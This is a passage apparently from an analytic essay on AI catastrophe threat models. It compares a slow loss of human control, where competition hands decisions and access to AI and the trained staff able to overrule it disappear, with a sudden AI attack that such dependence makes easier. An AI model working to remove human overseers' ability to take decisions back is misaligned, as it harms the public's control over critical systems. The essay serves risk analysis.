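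A slow loss of control also requires fewer of the other conditions. The AIs don't have to seek power or agree on a plan, since competition among their users would shift decisions to them anyway. People would give them access to companies, ministries and weapons. But people would still have to lose the ability to take decisions back, and the result would have to be bad for them. A society could give most of its cognitive work to cheap AI and avoid both outcomes if the systems served people well and courts, voters and trained staff could still overrule them.

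Cheap AI labor is not enough to cause a catastrophe here either, but it contributes more than it does to a sudden attack, because it gradually removes one safeguard, the trained staff who could take the work back. If many employers dismiss such staff at once, no single employer can restore those skills by changing its mind. Dependence on AIs would also leave society more exposed to a sudden attack, since the AIs would already be running the systems that an attacker would otherwise have to break into.
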